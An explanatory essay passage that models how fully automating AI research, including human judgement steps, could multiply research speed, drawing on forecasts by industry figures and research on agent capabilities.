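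The two experiments together covered only three research questions, and Owen and Bye point out that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier. The results nevertheless explain how AI could do much of a company's engineering without visibly changing the rate of progress, because someone still has to decide whether a result is real and what to do next.

### From partial to full automation

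Automating that remaining human work could be a very large last step. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 80 spent on engineering, 10 on judgement, and 10 on waiting for experiments that only more chips could speed up. If AI does the engineering almost instantly, the project takes 20 days. If the next model does the judgement almost instantly too, the project takes 10 days, so the last step doubles the speed of research.

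Now suppose that judgement takes 19 days and waiting takes one. Automating the engineering still reduces the project to 20 days, but automating judgement then reduces it to a single day, which makes research 20 times as fast. In general, the last step multiplies the speed of research by

$$1 + \frac{h}{c},$$

where $h$ is the time people still spend and $c$ is the time spent waiting for computers. Two companies could have automated exactly the same share of their research and be facing last steps of very different sizes.

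There is some reason to think that $c$ is fairly large. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has observed that algorithmic progress tends to go with access to computing power, and in *An Alien Mind* (2026) he describes new algorithms largely as discoveries made on the way to larger computers. Better researchers could reduce $c$ by designing experiments that need less computing power, but they would still need to run experiments.

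People could also hand over judgement to AI gradually. Suppose it takes a person 20 days to get a good result alone and two days to check one from an AI. If one in ten of the AI's results is good, finding a good one also takes 20 days of checking on average, so the AI saves no time. If one in five is good, it takes ten days, and if half are good, it takes four. The AI would become valuable quite quickly as its judgement improved, but a company would notice the change before it could stop checking the results. Epoch AI has begun to break AI research into more than sixty tasks and rate how far AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. If those ratings rise at different times, the last step should be easier to foresee.

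Pachocki expects progress to continue at its recent speed into recursive self-improvement. He writes that AI over the next few years will probably bring "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude" compared with what reasoning models have achieved since 2023. He is describing the total change over several years, which could come from one sudden jump or from twenty models, each slightly better than the last. His forecast rests on internal results that he does not describe, so outsiders cannot tell how large he expects any single step to be.

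Other leaders in the field are less certain. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a joint statement signed by senior figures at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to the statement, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, but it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress.

The model that takes over the last human task in AI research may be only slightly better than the model before it, even if it makes research much faster. The large gains would come in its successors. The first AGI would be a jump by this route only if it were one of those successors, which means that AI would have to automate AI research while it was still far from general.

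AI could master AI research before it could run a laboratory or a building site, because most AI research happens on computers and software can score many of the results automatically. But Kirgis and colleagues found that agents had trouble recognising when they had answered a question, abandoning a bad approach, and using their time and money sensibly. Nearly every skilled job requires those abilities, so an AI that had them would probably be close to general already. The first AGI would then have a very capable predecessor.

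The public might not see that predecessor. A company that automated its research would have good reason to use its best models internally and release few of them. In the example where $r$ is 2, if the company released one system in month 24 and the next in month 36, the public would see its software improve almost twelvefold in one step. Its staff would also have seen an intermediate system in month 30, so the largest step they saw would have been about fivefold.
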